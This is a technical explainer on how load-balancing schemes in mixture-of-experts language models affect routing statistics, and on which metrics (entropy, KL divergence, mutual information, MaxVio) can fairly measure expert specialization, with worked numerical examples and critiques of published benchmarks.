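# Measuring Expert Specialization in Mixture-of-Experts Models Under Different Load-Balancing Schemes

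## How experts are chosen and how their load is balanced

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of input. Most current examples are language models built on the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. An ordinary transformer layer contains one feed-forward network, which processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has N of these networks, which are the experts, and a router, a small learned function that picks the experts for each token. Training normally includes some pressure to keep the experts equally busy. This is necessary for engineering reasons, but it changes the statistics that researchers use to try to determine what each expert has specialized in.

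The sparse version of the layer goes back to Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, and its basic steps have changed little since. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a weight matrix, which gives one raw score per expert, and a softmax function turns the raw scores into positive numbers p_1(x), ..., p_N(x) that add up to 1. Only the k experts with the highest scores process the token (top-k routing). The layer then adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its score:

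y = Σ p_i(x) · FFN_i(x), summed over the k selected experts

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and a token's scores are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The two highest-scoring experts run, and the layer's output is 0.5 times the first expert's output plus 0.3 times the second's. Some models rescale these two weights to sum to 1, and some use a sigmoid function instead of the softmax. Each layer has its own router and experts, so expert 7 in one layer has no particular relation to expert 7 in the next. Some models also include a shared expert that every token uses regardless of the router.

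Mixture-of-experts models are attractive because they add capacity with little extra compute per token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 128 experts and k = 4, where each token uses about 3% of the experts in a layer while the model stores all of them.

Without load balancing, routers waste much of this capacity. Shazeer and colleagues observed that their router tended to send everything to the same few experts, and they explained why this imbalance reinforces itself. An expert that gets slightly more tokens early in training also gets more training, which makes it more useful and raises the router's scores for it further, while the neglected experts stay bad. Imbalance also causes hardware problems, because large models spread their experts over many devices. Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) point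 out in *BASE Layers* that a device with an overloaded expert can run out of memory, and that all the other devices have to wait for it.

### The balancing schemes

An expert's load is its share of all token assignments over some stated set of tokens. The most common way to even out the load is to add a penalty to the training objective. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, gave the load-balancing loss its usual form:

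loss = α · N · Σ f_i · P_i, summed over all N experts

Here f_i is expert i's load, P_i is the router's average score for expert i over the same tokens, and α sets the strength of the penalty (0.01 in their models). The factor N makes the sum equal 1 under perfect balance, whatever the number of experts. If a layer with four experts and k = 1 sends them 480, 300, 300 and 120 of 1,200 tokens, the loads are 0.4, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1. If the average scores are 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15, the loss before multiplying by α is 4 × 0.28 = 1.12.

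Only P_i carries the gradient. The load f_i comes from counting, and a count does not respond to a tiny change in the router's weights, so training treats it as a fixed number. Tao and colleagues show that, under top-1 softmax routing, the gradient on a single token's raw score for expert i is proportional to p_i · (f_i − Σ f_j · p_j). The term in brackets is the difference between the expert's load and the average load, weighted by that token's own scores. For a token in the four-expert layer with scores 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the weighted average is 0.31. Expert 1's load of 0.4 is above this average, so its score goes down, and the other three go up. This push applies to every token, including those for which expert 1 was the right choice, and it changes the same router weights that the language-modelling objective also trains.

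Bias-based balancing keeps the pressure out of the gradient. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, give each expert a number b_i, which starts at zero, and select the k experts with the highest p_i + b_i. After each batch they count the tokens c_i that each expert received and update the bias:

b_i ← b_i + u · sign(average count − c_i)

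with u = 0.001 in their main experiments. In the four-expert layer the average count is 300, so expert 1's bias drops by 0.001, expert 4's rises by 0.001 and the other two stay put. The size of the step is the same whether expert 1 has 480 tokens or 301. A token that scores expert 1 at 0.40 and expert 4 at 0.39 will switch to expert 4 after six such updates, when the gap between the biases has passed 0.01. The bias affects selection only. Expert 4's output still enters the sum with its unbiased score of 0.39.

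Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, describe the difference between the loss and the bias in terms of control engineering. The loss responds to the current imbalance and settles at a compromise with the language-modelling objective that leaves some imbalance. The bias accumulates over many batches, so it can keep growing until even an unused expert is selected again. For studying specialization, it matters more that the loss changes the router's weights while the bias is separate from them, so a researcher can examine the trained router with or without the bias. The bias still influences the router indirectly, because it affects which tokens each expert trains on, and the router's scores adapt to what the experts have learned.

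Assignment methods impose balance directly. At each training step, Lewis and colleagues find the assignment that maximizes the total token-expert score while giving every expert the same number of tokens. For example, suppose token A's scores for experts 1 and 2 are 0.9 and 0.8, and token B's are 0.9 and 0.1. Both tokens score highest with expert 1, but the best balanced assignment sends B to expert 1 and A to expert 2, for a total of 1.7. The reverse assignment totals 1.0. Sinkhorn routing, one of the methods in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), modifies this scheme and reaches approximate balance by repeatedly rescaling the table of scores.

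These methods are hard to use when the model generates text, because the matching for one token depends on later tokens. Lewis and colleagues therefore drop the even-load constraint at test time and send each token to its highest-scoring expert. This makes the load only roughly even, rather than exactly even as in training, which matters when measuring the finished model.

In *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*, Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022) reverse the selection by having each expert choose the fixed number of tokens that score highest for it. Expert choice makes load equal by construction, but one token may get several experts and another none. Information about future tokens leaks into the routing decision here too. Wang and colleagues calculate that a nine-layer model with 16 experts and an average of two experts per token could leak about 50 bits per token, more than the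 15 or so bits needed to identify the next token in their vocabulary of 32,000.

A cruder method is a capacity limit, the largest number of tokens an expert may process in one step. Designers usually set it to the equal share times a capacity factor somewhat above 1. Tokens over the limit are dropped, meaning they skip the expert and their vectors pass unchanged to the next layer through the residual connection, which carries a layer's input around the layer. How often this happens depends on what other balancing is in place. Fedus and colleagues typically saw fewer than 1% of tokens dropped when they used their balancing loss, whereas Zhou and colleagues found some experts 20–40% over capacity under ordinary routing.

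Dropping tokens also means that load can be counted before or after the drop. With a capacity factor of 1.25, the four-expert layer allows 375 tokens per expert, so expert 1 loses 105 of its 480. Tao and colleagues distinguish the assignments a router requests from those kept under the capacity limit, and warn that the kept counts can look well balanced only because the excess tokens were dropped. Studying what the router has learned requires the requested counts, while studying what the experts have learned requires the kept counts, because dropped tokens don't train the experts.

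### Measuring balance

Wang and colleagues introduced a simple measure of imbalance called MaxVio, short for maximal violation:

MaxVio = (largest count − equal share) / equal share

A value of zero means perfect balance. With 1,200 tokens and four experts, the equal share is 300. Counts of 480, 300, 300 and 120 give (480 − 300) / 300 = 0.6, which means the busiest expert has 60% more tokens than an equal share.

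MaxVio depends only on the load of the busiest expert relative to the average. Counts of 400, 400, 400 and 0 give 0.33, which is better than the result for the first set of counts, although one expert is now unused. Hou and Yurtsever make this criticism and report two other figures, the fraction of experts that are "dead" (less than 1% of an equal share) and the fraction that are "under-trained" (less than 25%). A quarter of the experts are dead in the second set of counts. None are dead in the first set, and expert 4, at 40% of an equal share, is not classed as under-trained.

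Tao and colleagues use an example with six tokens and two experts to show that the load-balancing loss, which researchers log throughout training, does not measure balance. Two tokens go to expert 1, each with a score of 1.0 for that expert. The other four go to expert 2, each with a score of 0.6 for expert 2 and 0.4 for expert 1. The loads are 1/3 and 2/3, the average scores are 3/5 and 2/5, and the loss is 14/15, which is lower than the value of 1 for perfect balance. The loss falls below 1 because the expert with the smaller load has the higher average score.

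The same group found the pattern in a real training run of a 48-layer model with 64 experts per layer and α = 0.05. The balancing loss fell by about 12% while the worst ratio of the busiest expert's load to the average load rose from 2.7 to 6.3, and the model got worse at predicting text. A second run, restarted from the same checkpoint with α = 0.005, showed neither problem. This is one configuration, and the group did not record the figures needed to link the pattern to the six-token mechanism specifically. Still, the first run shows that a low balancing loss can't replace a count of the load.

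### Balancing scope

Whether load is even depends on the set of tokens over which it is measured, called the balancing scope. The choice of scope can allow or prevent specialization by subject.

Training updates the model's weights once per global batch of text. This batch is too big for one device, so it is split into micro-batches across many devices, and often across several successive passes as well. The narrowest scope in common use for balancing expert load is a single sequence of text, followed by the micro-batch on one device. Devices can widen the scope by pooling their counts of tokens per expert across all the micro-batches they are processing at that moment. They can widen it further by keeping a running count over successive passes until it approximates the count for the global batch.

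Many training frameworks computed the loss per micro-batch by default, as Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, pointed out. For large language models a micro-batch often holds only a handful of sequences, and engineers commonly fill it with text from one source. So the loss in practice demanded something close to even load within each document. With G devices, the two versions of the loss are

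micro-batch: (1/G) · Σ_j (N · Σ_i f_i^j · P_i^j)

global batch: N · Σ_i f̄_i · P̄_i

where the superscript j marks a quantity computed on device j alone and the bar marks an average over all devices.

A small example shows how much the micro-batch and global losses can differ. Suppose one device holds code, another holds law, and the layer has four experts with k = 1. The router splits code equally between experts 1 and 2, and law equally between experts 3 and 4. Assume for simplicity that the average scores equal the loads. On the code device the loads are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the loss is 4 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. The law device also gives 2, so the micro-batch loss is 2, twice its balanced value. Pooled over both devices, every expert has a load of 0.25, so the same routing gives a global loss of 1, the balanced value. Using the global loss adds little time because the devices only need to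 exchange one count per expert. Qiu and colleagues put the added time at under 3% with suitable settings.

Lewis and colleagues had earlier recognized another form of this problem and shuffled tokens across devices before solving their matching problem. They reasoned that tokens within one device's sequence usually belong to the same domain, which could prevent experts from specializing by domain.

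Differences in scope also make it harder to compare methods. Wang and colleagues report a MaxVio of 0.04 for their bias and 0.72 for a conventional loss in models with one billion parameters, measured over a whole validation set. But they define the loss over one sequence and update the bias once per batch, so some of the gap may come from scope. In experiments that gave the methods the same scope, scope mattered more than the choice of method.

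### What specialization can mean

Researchers use "specialization" for several properties that need not occur together. In the weakest sense, experts are specialized if they receive different inputs, which is easy to arrange without any learning. Hash layers, which *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* also covers, assign tokens to experts by a fixed rule. If that rule is arbitrary, each expert gets its own vocabulary, but the tokens in it have no common meaning.

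Experts may also compute different functions. Routing statistics can't show whether they do, because two experts can receive different tokens and apply nearly the same transformation to them. To find out, researchers have to examine the experts' outputs or run an experiment, such as removing one expert from the trained model.

Specialization can also mean that the inputs an expert receives match something a person would recognize, which is what most people have in mind when they talk about "the medical expert" or "the code expert". The match could be with a domain label, a coarse tag for a text's source or subject, such as code, law or Chinese literature. It could also be with a concept, a finer unit of meaning or function that a token carries in its context, such as a closing bracket in LaTeX or a disease name.

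Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, care most about this match with human categories. Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron responds to many unrelated things. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that mixture-of-experts models offer a better unit of study. Neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated things than those in ordinary feed-forward networks, and the router limits each expert to a related family of tokens, so a researcher could treat a whole expert as one interpretable module. If that works, researchers could use the router's choices to follow what the model is processing, with a tiny fraction of the effort of studying neurons one by one.

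The argument depends on the family of tokens being related, which is disputed. Shazeer and colleagues reported in 2017 that their experts became highly specialized by syntax and semantics, but later attempts to find readable patterns have mostly had disappointing results. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, think researchers have been looking for the wrong thing. Text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so each expert must take several. Their evidence favours experts taking categories with no common theme over similar ones, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, which would make a medical expert. One of their two explanations is that unrelated categories seldom occur together and so interfere less within one expert. The other is load balancing. If a small batch contains few subjects and the loss spreads its tokens over all experts,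 each subject is split among many experts and each expert ends up with a mix of subjects.

The second explanation implies a prediction about balancing schemes, so it would be useful to compare how readable the experts are under each scheme. That comparison requires a numerical measure of readability.

### What a fair metric needs

Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) note in *MoE Routing Testbed* that no metric of expert specialization is widely accepted. One reason is that a balancing scheme always changes the load, and many candidate metrics change with the load even when the link between experts and subjects stays the same.

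Suppose the router in the four-expert layer with loads of 0.4, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1 ignores subject matter entirely. Expert 1 would look like a code expert on a chart of expert use for code, because it processes 40% of the code tokens, but it also processes 40% of the tokens in law and every other subject. Balancing the layer perfectly, without making the router sensitive to subject, lowers the top expert's share of code tokens to 25%. A researcher who used this share as a metric would wrongly conclude that balancing had destroyed some specialization, when the experts had none to begin with. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat even load as evidence of specialization. Li (2026) cautions in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* that even load helps the hardware but does not show that experts have divided up knowledge in a useful way.

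A metric needs a known chance baseline, the value it takes when routing and labels are unrelated. Falke and colleagues use routing purity, which is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common domain, averaged over experts. They give its range as 1/N to 1, or 1/32 to 1 for their 32 experts. With their eight domains, however, the most common domain must account for at least 1/8 of an expert's tokens, so the minimum purity is 0.125, which means no specialization. If one domain made up 60% of the text, purity would be about 0.6 even if routing were unrelated to domain. The baseline rises further when experts receive few tokens, as some do under weak balancing. An expert that receives a single token always has a purity of 1. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the metric gives a baseline that accounts for these effects.

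It also needs a known maximum under the balancing scheme, because balance can make a perfect score impossible. Suppose that code makes up 60% of the tokens, mathematics 30% and law 10%, and that four experts must each take exactly 25%. Two experts can be pure code and a third pure mathematics. The fourth then takes the remaining 10 points of code, 5 of mathematics and 10 of law, for a purity of 0.4. The average is 0.85, and no router that satisfies the constraint can do better. Falke and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on eight equally large domains (Wikipedia in eight languages with mostly distinct scripts) with 32 experts and k = 4, so that each language can have four experts to itself. They also build a reference router that sends language-specific tokens to the matching experts, and compare learned routers against it.

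The scope over which load is balanced can limit measured domain specialization to chance level. If every sequence comes from one domain and load is exactly even within every sequence, each domain's tokens are spread evenly over all the experts, and no metric based on domain labels can detect specialization. The experts could still specialize in concepts. For example, one might process closing brackets and another variable names within every sequence, while the load stays even.

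Finally, the metric must not change when only the load changes. At a minimum, a router that ignores the labels should score at the baseline whether its load is even or heavily skewed. Trained routers can differ in load while both being sensitive to subject, so a metric used to compare them must also separate differences in specialization from differences in load. The comparison also has to use matching sets of tokens. Falke and colleagues found that their figures varied considerably with the set of tokens counted, and they always used the full global batch, even for models trained with load balanced over a single sequence.

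## Routing entropy and why balancing distorts it

Entropy measures the evenness of a set of probabilities, and researchers often report it as a sign of how specialized a router is. For probabilities q_1, ..., q_N it is

H(q) = −Σ q_i · ln q_i

The entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability, and ln N when all N options are equally likely. With four experts, the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.386 nats (the unit for entropy computed with the natural logarithm). The term "routing entropy" has no agreed meaning. Papers apply the formula to at least three different sets of probabilities, and load balancing acts directly on one of them.

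### Three quantities with the same name

Per-token entropy uses the router's scores for a single token, p_1(x), ..., p_N(x), and researchers usually average it over many tokens. It is low when the router strongly prefers one expert. *From Score Distributions to Balance* (2025) uses per-token entropy to judge how freely a running model can move tokens away from busy experts. If a token's scores are nearly flat, several experts suit it about equally well, so sending it to a less busy one should do little harm.

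Marginal routing entropy is calculated from the distribution of load across experts over all tokens. It is highest when load is even, so it measures balance. *MoRE* (2026) reports this quantity as "routing entropy", divided by ln N so that its maximum is 1.

Conditional routing entropy given the domain is the average, across domains, of the entropy of p(e|d), the share of domain d's assignments that go to expert e. It is low when each domain uses only a few experts.

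Engineers who want even load aim for high marginal entropy, whereas Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, want "decisive and low-entropy" routing, meaning low per-token entropy. So a report that a balancing scheme "raised routing entropy" could mean that the routing of each token became less decisive, that the load became more even, or that each domain's tokens spread over more experts.

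### Four routers compared

Take a layer with four experts and k = 1, and text that is one quarter each code, law, medicine and Chinese literature. Consider four routers:

- The collapsed router gives expert 1 a score of 1 for every token.
- The random router gives every expert a score of 0.25 and picks one by lot.
- The domain router gives a score of 1 to the one expert reserved for the token's domain.
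- The hash router picks an expert by a fixed, arbitrary rule based on the token's identity, as hash layers do, and gives that expert a score of 1. Assume that the rule spreads each domain's tokens evenly.

| Router | Per-token entropy | Marginal entropy | Conditional entropy given the domain | I(E;D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 |
| Domain | 0 | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |
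| Hash | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 |

The domain router and the hash router have the same per-token entropy and the same marginal entropy, because both route every token with certainty and balance the load perfectly. Only the domain router has experts that match subjects. The conditional entropy given the domain is 0 for the domain router but not for the hash router. However, it is also 0 for the collapsed router, which has no specialization.

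Subtracting one entropy from the other solves this problem. The last column is the routing mutual information, which is how much knowing the selected expert tells about the domain:

I(E;D) = H(E) − H(E|D)

Here H(E) is the marginal entropy and H(E|D) is the conditional entropy given the domain. Only the domain router has a value above 0.

A real hash router would not score exactly 0. Some tokens are much more common in code than in law, so the choice of expert would carry a little information about the domain. This small score would reflect differences in vocabulary rather than anything the router learned.

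### Distance from uniform mixes load with specialization

Some papers measure specialization by how far a domain's expert use is from uniform. The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If u is the uniform distribution, which gives every expert 1/N, the divergence simplifies to

KL(q || u) = Σ q_i · ln(q_i / (1/N)) = ln N − H(q)

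So it is the same information as the entropy, turned upside down. Averaging over equally weighted domains gives

mean KL(p(e|d) || u) = ln N − H(E|D)

Now add and subtract the marginal entropy H(E) on the right-hand side:

mean KL(p(e|d) || u) = [H(E) − H(E|D)] + [ln N − H(E)] = I(E;D) + KL(p(e) || u)

The average distance from uniform is therefore the routing mutual information plus the distance of the overall load from uniform. The mutual information measures specialization, while the load term measures only imbalance across experts. The collapsed router and the domain router both get the maximum of 1.386 on this measure, but the collapsed router's score comes entirely from the load term and the domain router's entirely from the mutual information.

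The mistake can also reverse a comparison between less extreme routers. The router in the previous section that ignored subject matter and had loads of 0.4, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1 scores 0.096, all from the load term. A balanced router that sends 40% of each domain's tokens to that domain's own expert and 20% to each of the other three scores 0.054, all from mutual information. Ranking the two by distance from uniform would therefore make the router with no specialization look more specialized. Better balancing also lowers the score even if specialization doesn't change.

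The load term may be small in a well-balanced model. Hou and Yurtsever found that marginal entropy stayed within 3% of ln 64 in their models with 64 experts, which limits the load term to about 0.12 nats. Each increase in the strength of the balancing loss further reduced the mutual information between experts and domains, which marginal entropy alone would not have shown.

Concentration without domain specialization also seems to occur in real models. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined three open models on nine subject areas from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. For each subject, they listed the k experts with the highest average router scores. They then compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of shared experts divided by the number of distinct experts across both lists. Two lists of eight that share seven experts have a similarity of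 7/9, or 0.78. The overall similarity was about 0.87 in all three models, so the lists were nearly the same for every subject. The researchers call this recurring group of experts a "standing committee".

This probably overstates the overlap across ordinary text. By default they recorded the router's scores only at the last token of each question, and in a multiple-choice test that token is likely to be part of similar formatting in every subject. The comparison also ignores experts outside the top k, which they think handle most of the subject-specific knowledge. Still, a committee like this would make routing less uniform in every subject without making any expert a specialist.

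### What the DBES scores can show

The measure appears in *DBES*, a recent benchmark from Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026). They ran several large models on nine datasets and recorded which experts the models used while generating answers. Their "routing specialization" is the KL divergence between a domain's expert use and uniform use, averaged over layers. Their "domain isolation" is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between a domain's expert use and that of each of the other eight. It is 0 if every domain uses the experts in the same proportions, and 1 if a domain shares no experts with the others.

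The table gives both scores for the medical questions and averaged over the nine datasets. "Thinking" models write out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | Experts / selected | Ceiling ln(N/k) | Specialization, medical | Specialization, mean | Isolation, medical | Isolation, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 128 / 8 | 2.77 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 256 / 8 | 3.47 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
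| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 128 / 8 | 2.77 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 128 / 8 | 2.77 | 1.09 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

*DBES* interprets the gap between Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 as a difference in strategy, with Qwen's experts divided by domain and DeepSeek's knowledge spread across its experts.

The score's maximum depends on the number of experts, N, and the number each token is routed to, k. A token's k assignments go to different experts, so no expert can have more than 1/k of a domain's assignments, and the divergence can't exceed ln(N/k). Wang and colleagues intended to remove the influence of N and k by multiplying the counts by N/k, but they then divide each layer's values by their sum, which cancels the factor. Dividing the medical scores by their maximums instead gives 36% for Qwen3-235B and 9% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 has the higher maximum, so the difference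 in maximums doesn't explain its lower score.

Uneven load might explain part of the gap. The averages of 0.76 and 0.24 each combine mutual information with a load term, as in the decomposition above, and the published scores don't separate the two. A load term of 0.12 nats, the maximum possible in Hou and Yurtsever's models, would be half of DeepSeek-R1's average.

Domain isolation helps here because it is 0 for any router that ignores domains, however uneven its load. But it also depends on load. If code uses four experts in the proportions 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and law uses them in the proportions 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, the isolation between them is 0.14. If a fifth expert then takes half the tokens in both domains, and the proportions among the other four stay the same, the mutual information falls by half, but the isolation falls by more than three quarters, to 0.03. A busy expert that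 all domains share therefore lowers isolation, even though it can raise routing specialization.

The two Qwen3-30B models are a useful comparison because they have the same number of experts and the same k. The Thinking version has higher average specialization than the Instruct version but lower average isolation. On one of the coding datasets, specialization rises from 0.44 in Instruct to 0.64 in Thinking, while isolation falls from 0.54 to 0.41. *DBES* attributes the higher specialization to a need for more precise routing during reasoning. Both scores fit better with the possibility that written reasoning has a common style across subjects and draws on a common set of experts.

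Qwen3-235B, however, beats DeepSeek-R1 on both scores. Busy experts shared between datasets would have lowered its isolation, so this suggests a real difference in how much the two models separate these datasets. Falke and colleagues note that DeepSeek's models use bias-based balancing, but that may not explain the difference, because DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B also differ in training data, the number of experts and whether they have a shared expert. They also processed different text, because each model generated its own answers.

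The exact values may also be unreliable. The nine datasets include two portions of the same medical exam, which the isolation formula counts as separate domains. The two portions have almost identical scores in every model, so each model probably routes them almost identically. If their similarity is close to 1, leaving out the duplicate would raise medical isolation from 0.58 to about 0.66 for Qwen3-235B, and from 0.31 to about 0.35 for DeepSeek-R1. A robustness check in the same paper also lists a specialization of 2.34 for Qwen3-235B, three times the average in the main results.

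### The stiffness score

*DBES* also proposes a "routing stiffness score", meant to show how little a router responds to random noise. For m tokens and N experts it is

average over random signs of (1/(m·N)) · Σ σ_ie · p_e(x_i), summed over all tokens i and experts e

Each σ_ie is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the router. The paper interprets a value near 0 as a sign of a specialized router.

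But the expected value is 0 for every router, because the scores are fixed and each random sign averages to 0, so the sum of their products does too. The formula is modelled on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs. Rademacher complexity stays above 0 because it uses the best-fitting function for each pattern of signs. The stiffness score omits this step because it is computed for a single trained router.

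The published values appear to shrink towards 0 as the number of samples grows. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking they are about 0.00004 with 500 samples, 0.00002 with 1,000 and 0.00001 with 2,000. A real property of the router would settle at some value instead. Averaging noise over twice as many draws normally shrinks it by a factor of about 1.4, so the faster fall here suggests that the calculation differed somewhat from the published formula.

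Perhaps the code took absolute values before averaging, which would make the result positive, but the interpretation would still be wrong. For one token and four experts, a router with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would get 0.25, while a router with equal scores would get about 0.09. The more decisive router would therefore have the higher value and look less "stiff".

As further support, Wang and colleagues offer an experiment in which they used the stiffness score and a measure of routing consistency to choose experts in Qwen3-30B, then fine-tuned the model to send medical and legal text to those experts. Accuracy in those domains rose from 66% to 94.48%. But fine-tuning on medical and legal text could raise accuracy by itself, so showing that the metrics helped would require a control run with the same data and randomly chosen experts.

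### Measures based on router scores

Other metrics measure only how highly the router scores the experts it selects. One is the top-k score sum, the total score of the selected experts. Another is score variance, which is high when an expert scores high for some tokens and low for others.

These measures depend on the function that converts raw scores into scores. Suppose a token's raw scores for four experts are 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router selects the top two (k = 2). With softmax, those two experts receive 0.88 of the total score. With a sigmoid, which converts each raw score separately and does not make the results add up to 1, they receive 0.68. If every raw score rises by 2, the softmax share stays at 0.88 but the sigmoid share falls to 0.55, even though the router still selects the same two experts.

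Training complicates this further because routers adapt to the function. Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro (2026), in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, trained one-billion-parameter models with k = 2 that differed only in this function. They compared softmax with three alternatives that can give some experts a score of exactly 0. The top-2 score sum was 0.34 under softmax, and 0.54, 0.75 and 0.85 under the alternatives. Validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on, was nearly the same for all four, between 3.232 and 3.244. The raw scores of routers trained with the alternatives also had less than half the spread of the softmax router's.

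A top-k score sum can therefore more than double without any sign that the model has improved at its task. The sum is more useful for comparing models with the same function, such as models that differ only in balancing scope. Even then, it measures confidence, which is as high as possible for the hash router in the earlier example.

### When training targets the metric

Several groups have responded to the conflict between balance and specialization by adding a loss that rewards specialization. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, fine-tuned existing models with two such losses. Their variance loss is

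loss = −(1/N) · Σ (s_ij − s̄_j)², summed over all tokens i and experts j

where s_ij is the weight of expert j for token i after top-k selection, and s̄_j is that expert's average weight over the batch. Minimizing the loss maximizes the variance. Their other loss pushes the outputs of experts selected for the same token towards being orthogonal, meaning that the output vectors point in unrelated directions. They report that routing variance rose by more than 150%, and that overlap between experts fell by up to 45%.

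The rise in variance shows that training optimized the loss as intended. It can't show on its own that the experts specialized, because a router can raise its score variance without specialization. In the example with four routers, the variance of each expert's score is 0.1875 for both the domain router and the hash router. A router can also raise the variance without changing which experts it selects. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one of the models in the study, has 64 experts and selects 6. If load is even and the six selected experts have equal weights, the variance by this formula is about 0.0024. If nearly all of the weight moves to one of the six, and those top choices are also spread evenly across the experts, it rises to about 0.0154. Guo and colleagues report values just above 0.010, within that range.

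The overlap result has a similar weakness, because the orthogonality loss trains the experts to produce dissimilar outputs. Accuracy on other tasks is more independent evidence, and the method had the best result in over 85% of 33 comparisons across three models. This supports the claim that the method trains better models, but it doesn't show that experts match domains or concepts.

Adding the new losses hardly changed the load balance as long as the ordinary balancing loss remained, so uneven load can't explain the difference in variance between those runs. It could contribute to differences from runs without the balancing loss, since removing that loss raised MaxVio from 2.48 to 6.14 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

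Hu and colleagues have the same problem with per-token entropy. One of their losses aims to link the experts in adjacent layers. For each token, it multiplies an expert's score in one layer by the highest k scores in the next, and rewards large products. As written, the formula sums over all experts in the first layer. Their scores add up to 1, so they drop out and leave only the sum of the top k scores in the next layer. The loss therefore rewards confident routing directly, and lower routing entropy is expected. Hu and colleagues nevertheless list the lower entropy as one sign of stronger specialization. As with Guo and colleagues, the improvements in text prediction and task accuracy are better evidence that the method is useful.

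*DBES* proposes training on its own specialization score, with a loss that rewards distance from uniform expert use. If a batch mixes many domains, the easiest way to increase that reward is to send all of them to the same few experts. The ordinary balancing loss would then oppose the new one, and the result would depend largely on their relative strengths. A convincing test of any loss needs a measure that training did not target.

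### Two kinds of expert collapse

Entropy and load can also look normal when experts have failed to specialize. Li, Jin and colleagues studied this in models with about 50 billion parameters, 512 experts per layer and k = 8, and they distinguish two kinds of collapse. In "over-specialization", a few experts receive most of the tokens and the rest barely train. The term is confusing, since an expert that receives tokens from every subject isn't a specialist. In "under-specialization", every expert receives a similar share of tokens, but the router scores them about equally and they end up doing similar work.

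The top-k margin is the difference between a token's highest raw score and its k-th highest. A small margin means that the selected experts are nearly tied, which suggests they are interchangeable. A second diagnostic computes MaxVio from the weights that experts receive, rather than from token counts. For example, if half the tokens go to experts 1 and 2 and the other half go to experts 3 and 4, all four experts process the same number of tokens, and the ordinary MaxVio is 0. But if the first expert in each pair receives a weight of 0.9 and the second receives 0.1, experts 1 and 3 each have 0.45 of the total weight. An equal share would be 0.25, so the MaxVio by weight is 0.8.

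In the models Li and colleagues trained, early layers tended to under-specialize and later layers to over-specialize. This pattern may not be general, because *From Score Distributions to Balance* found the most skewed scores in early and late layers and the flattest in the middle. Like other score-based measures, the margin depends on the scale of the raw scores, and nearly tied scores don't prove that the experts do the same thing.

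In a follow-up, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether the experts mattered. They trained a model with about 60 billion parameters and 768 experts per layer, using bias-based balancing. The training loss and balance metrics looked normal, but the expert weights in some early layers shrank to around a tenth of the size of those in healthy layers. Model quality barely changed when they switched off every routed expert in the affected layers, which showed that the router was distributing tokens evenly among experts that contributed almost nothing.

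## Mutual information between experts and domain labels

Routing mutual information comes from a table that counts how many tokens of each domain went to each expert. Suppose a layer with two experts and k = 1 processes 100 tokens of code and 100 of law:

| | Code | Law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Expert 2 | 10 | 70 | 80 |

Dividing each count by 200 gives the joint probability p(e,d). Expert 1 handles 60% of all tokens, so if routing ignored the domain it would get 60 of the code tokens and 60 of the law tokens. The mutual information compares the actual table with that expectation:

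I(E;D) = Σ p(e,d) · ln [ p(e,d) / (p(e) · p(d)) ], summed over all experts and domains

The ratios inside the logarithm are 90/60 = 1.5, 30/60 = 0.5, 10/40 = 0.25 and 70/40 = 1.75. The mutual information is therefore 0.45 · ln 1.5 + 0.15 · ln 0.5 + 0.05 · ln 0.25 + 0.35 · ln 1.75 = 0.205 nats, the same value as the earlier formula, H(E) − H(E|D), gives. If routing is independent of domain, every ratio is 1 and the mutual information is 0, even when the load is uneven. When k is above 1, each of a token's k assignments is counted separately. Each layer needs its own table.

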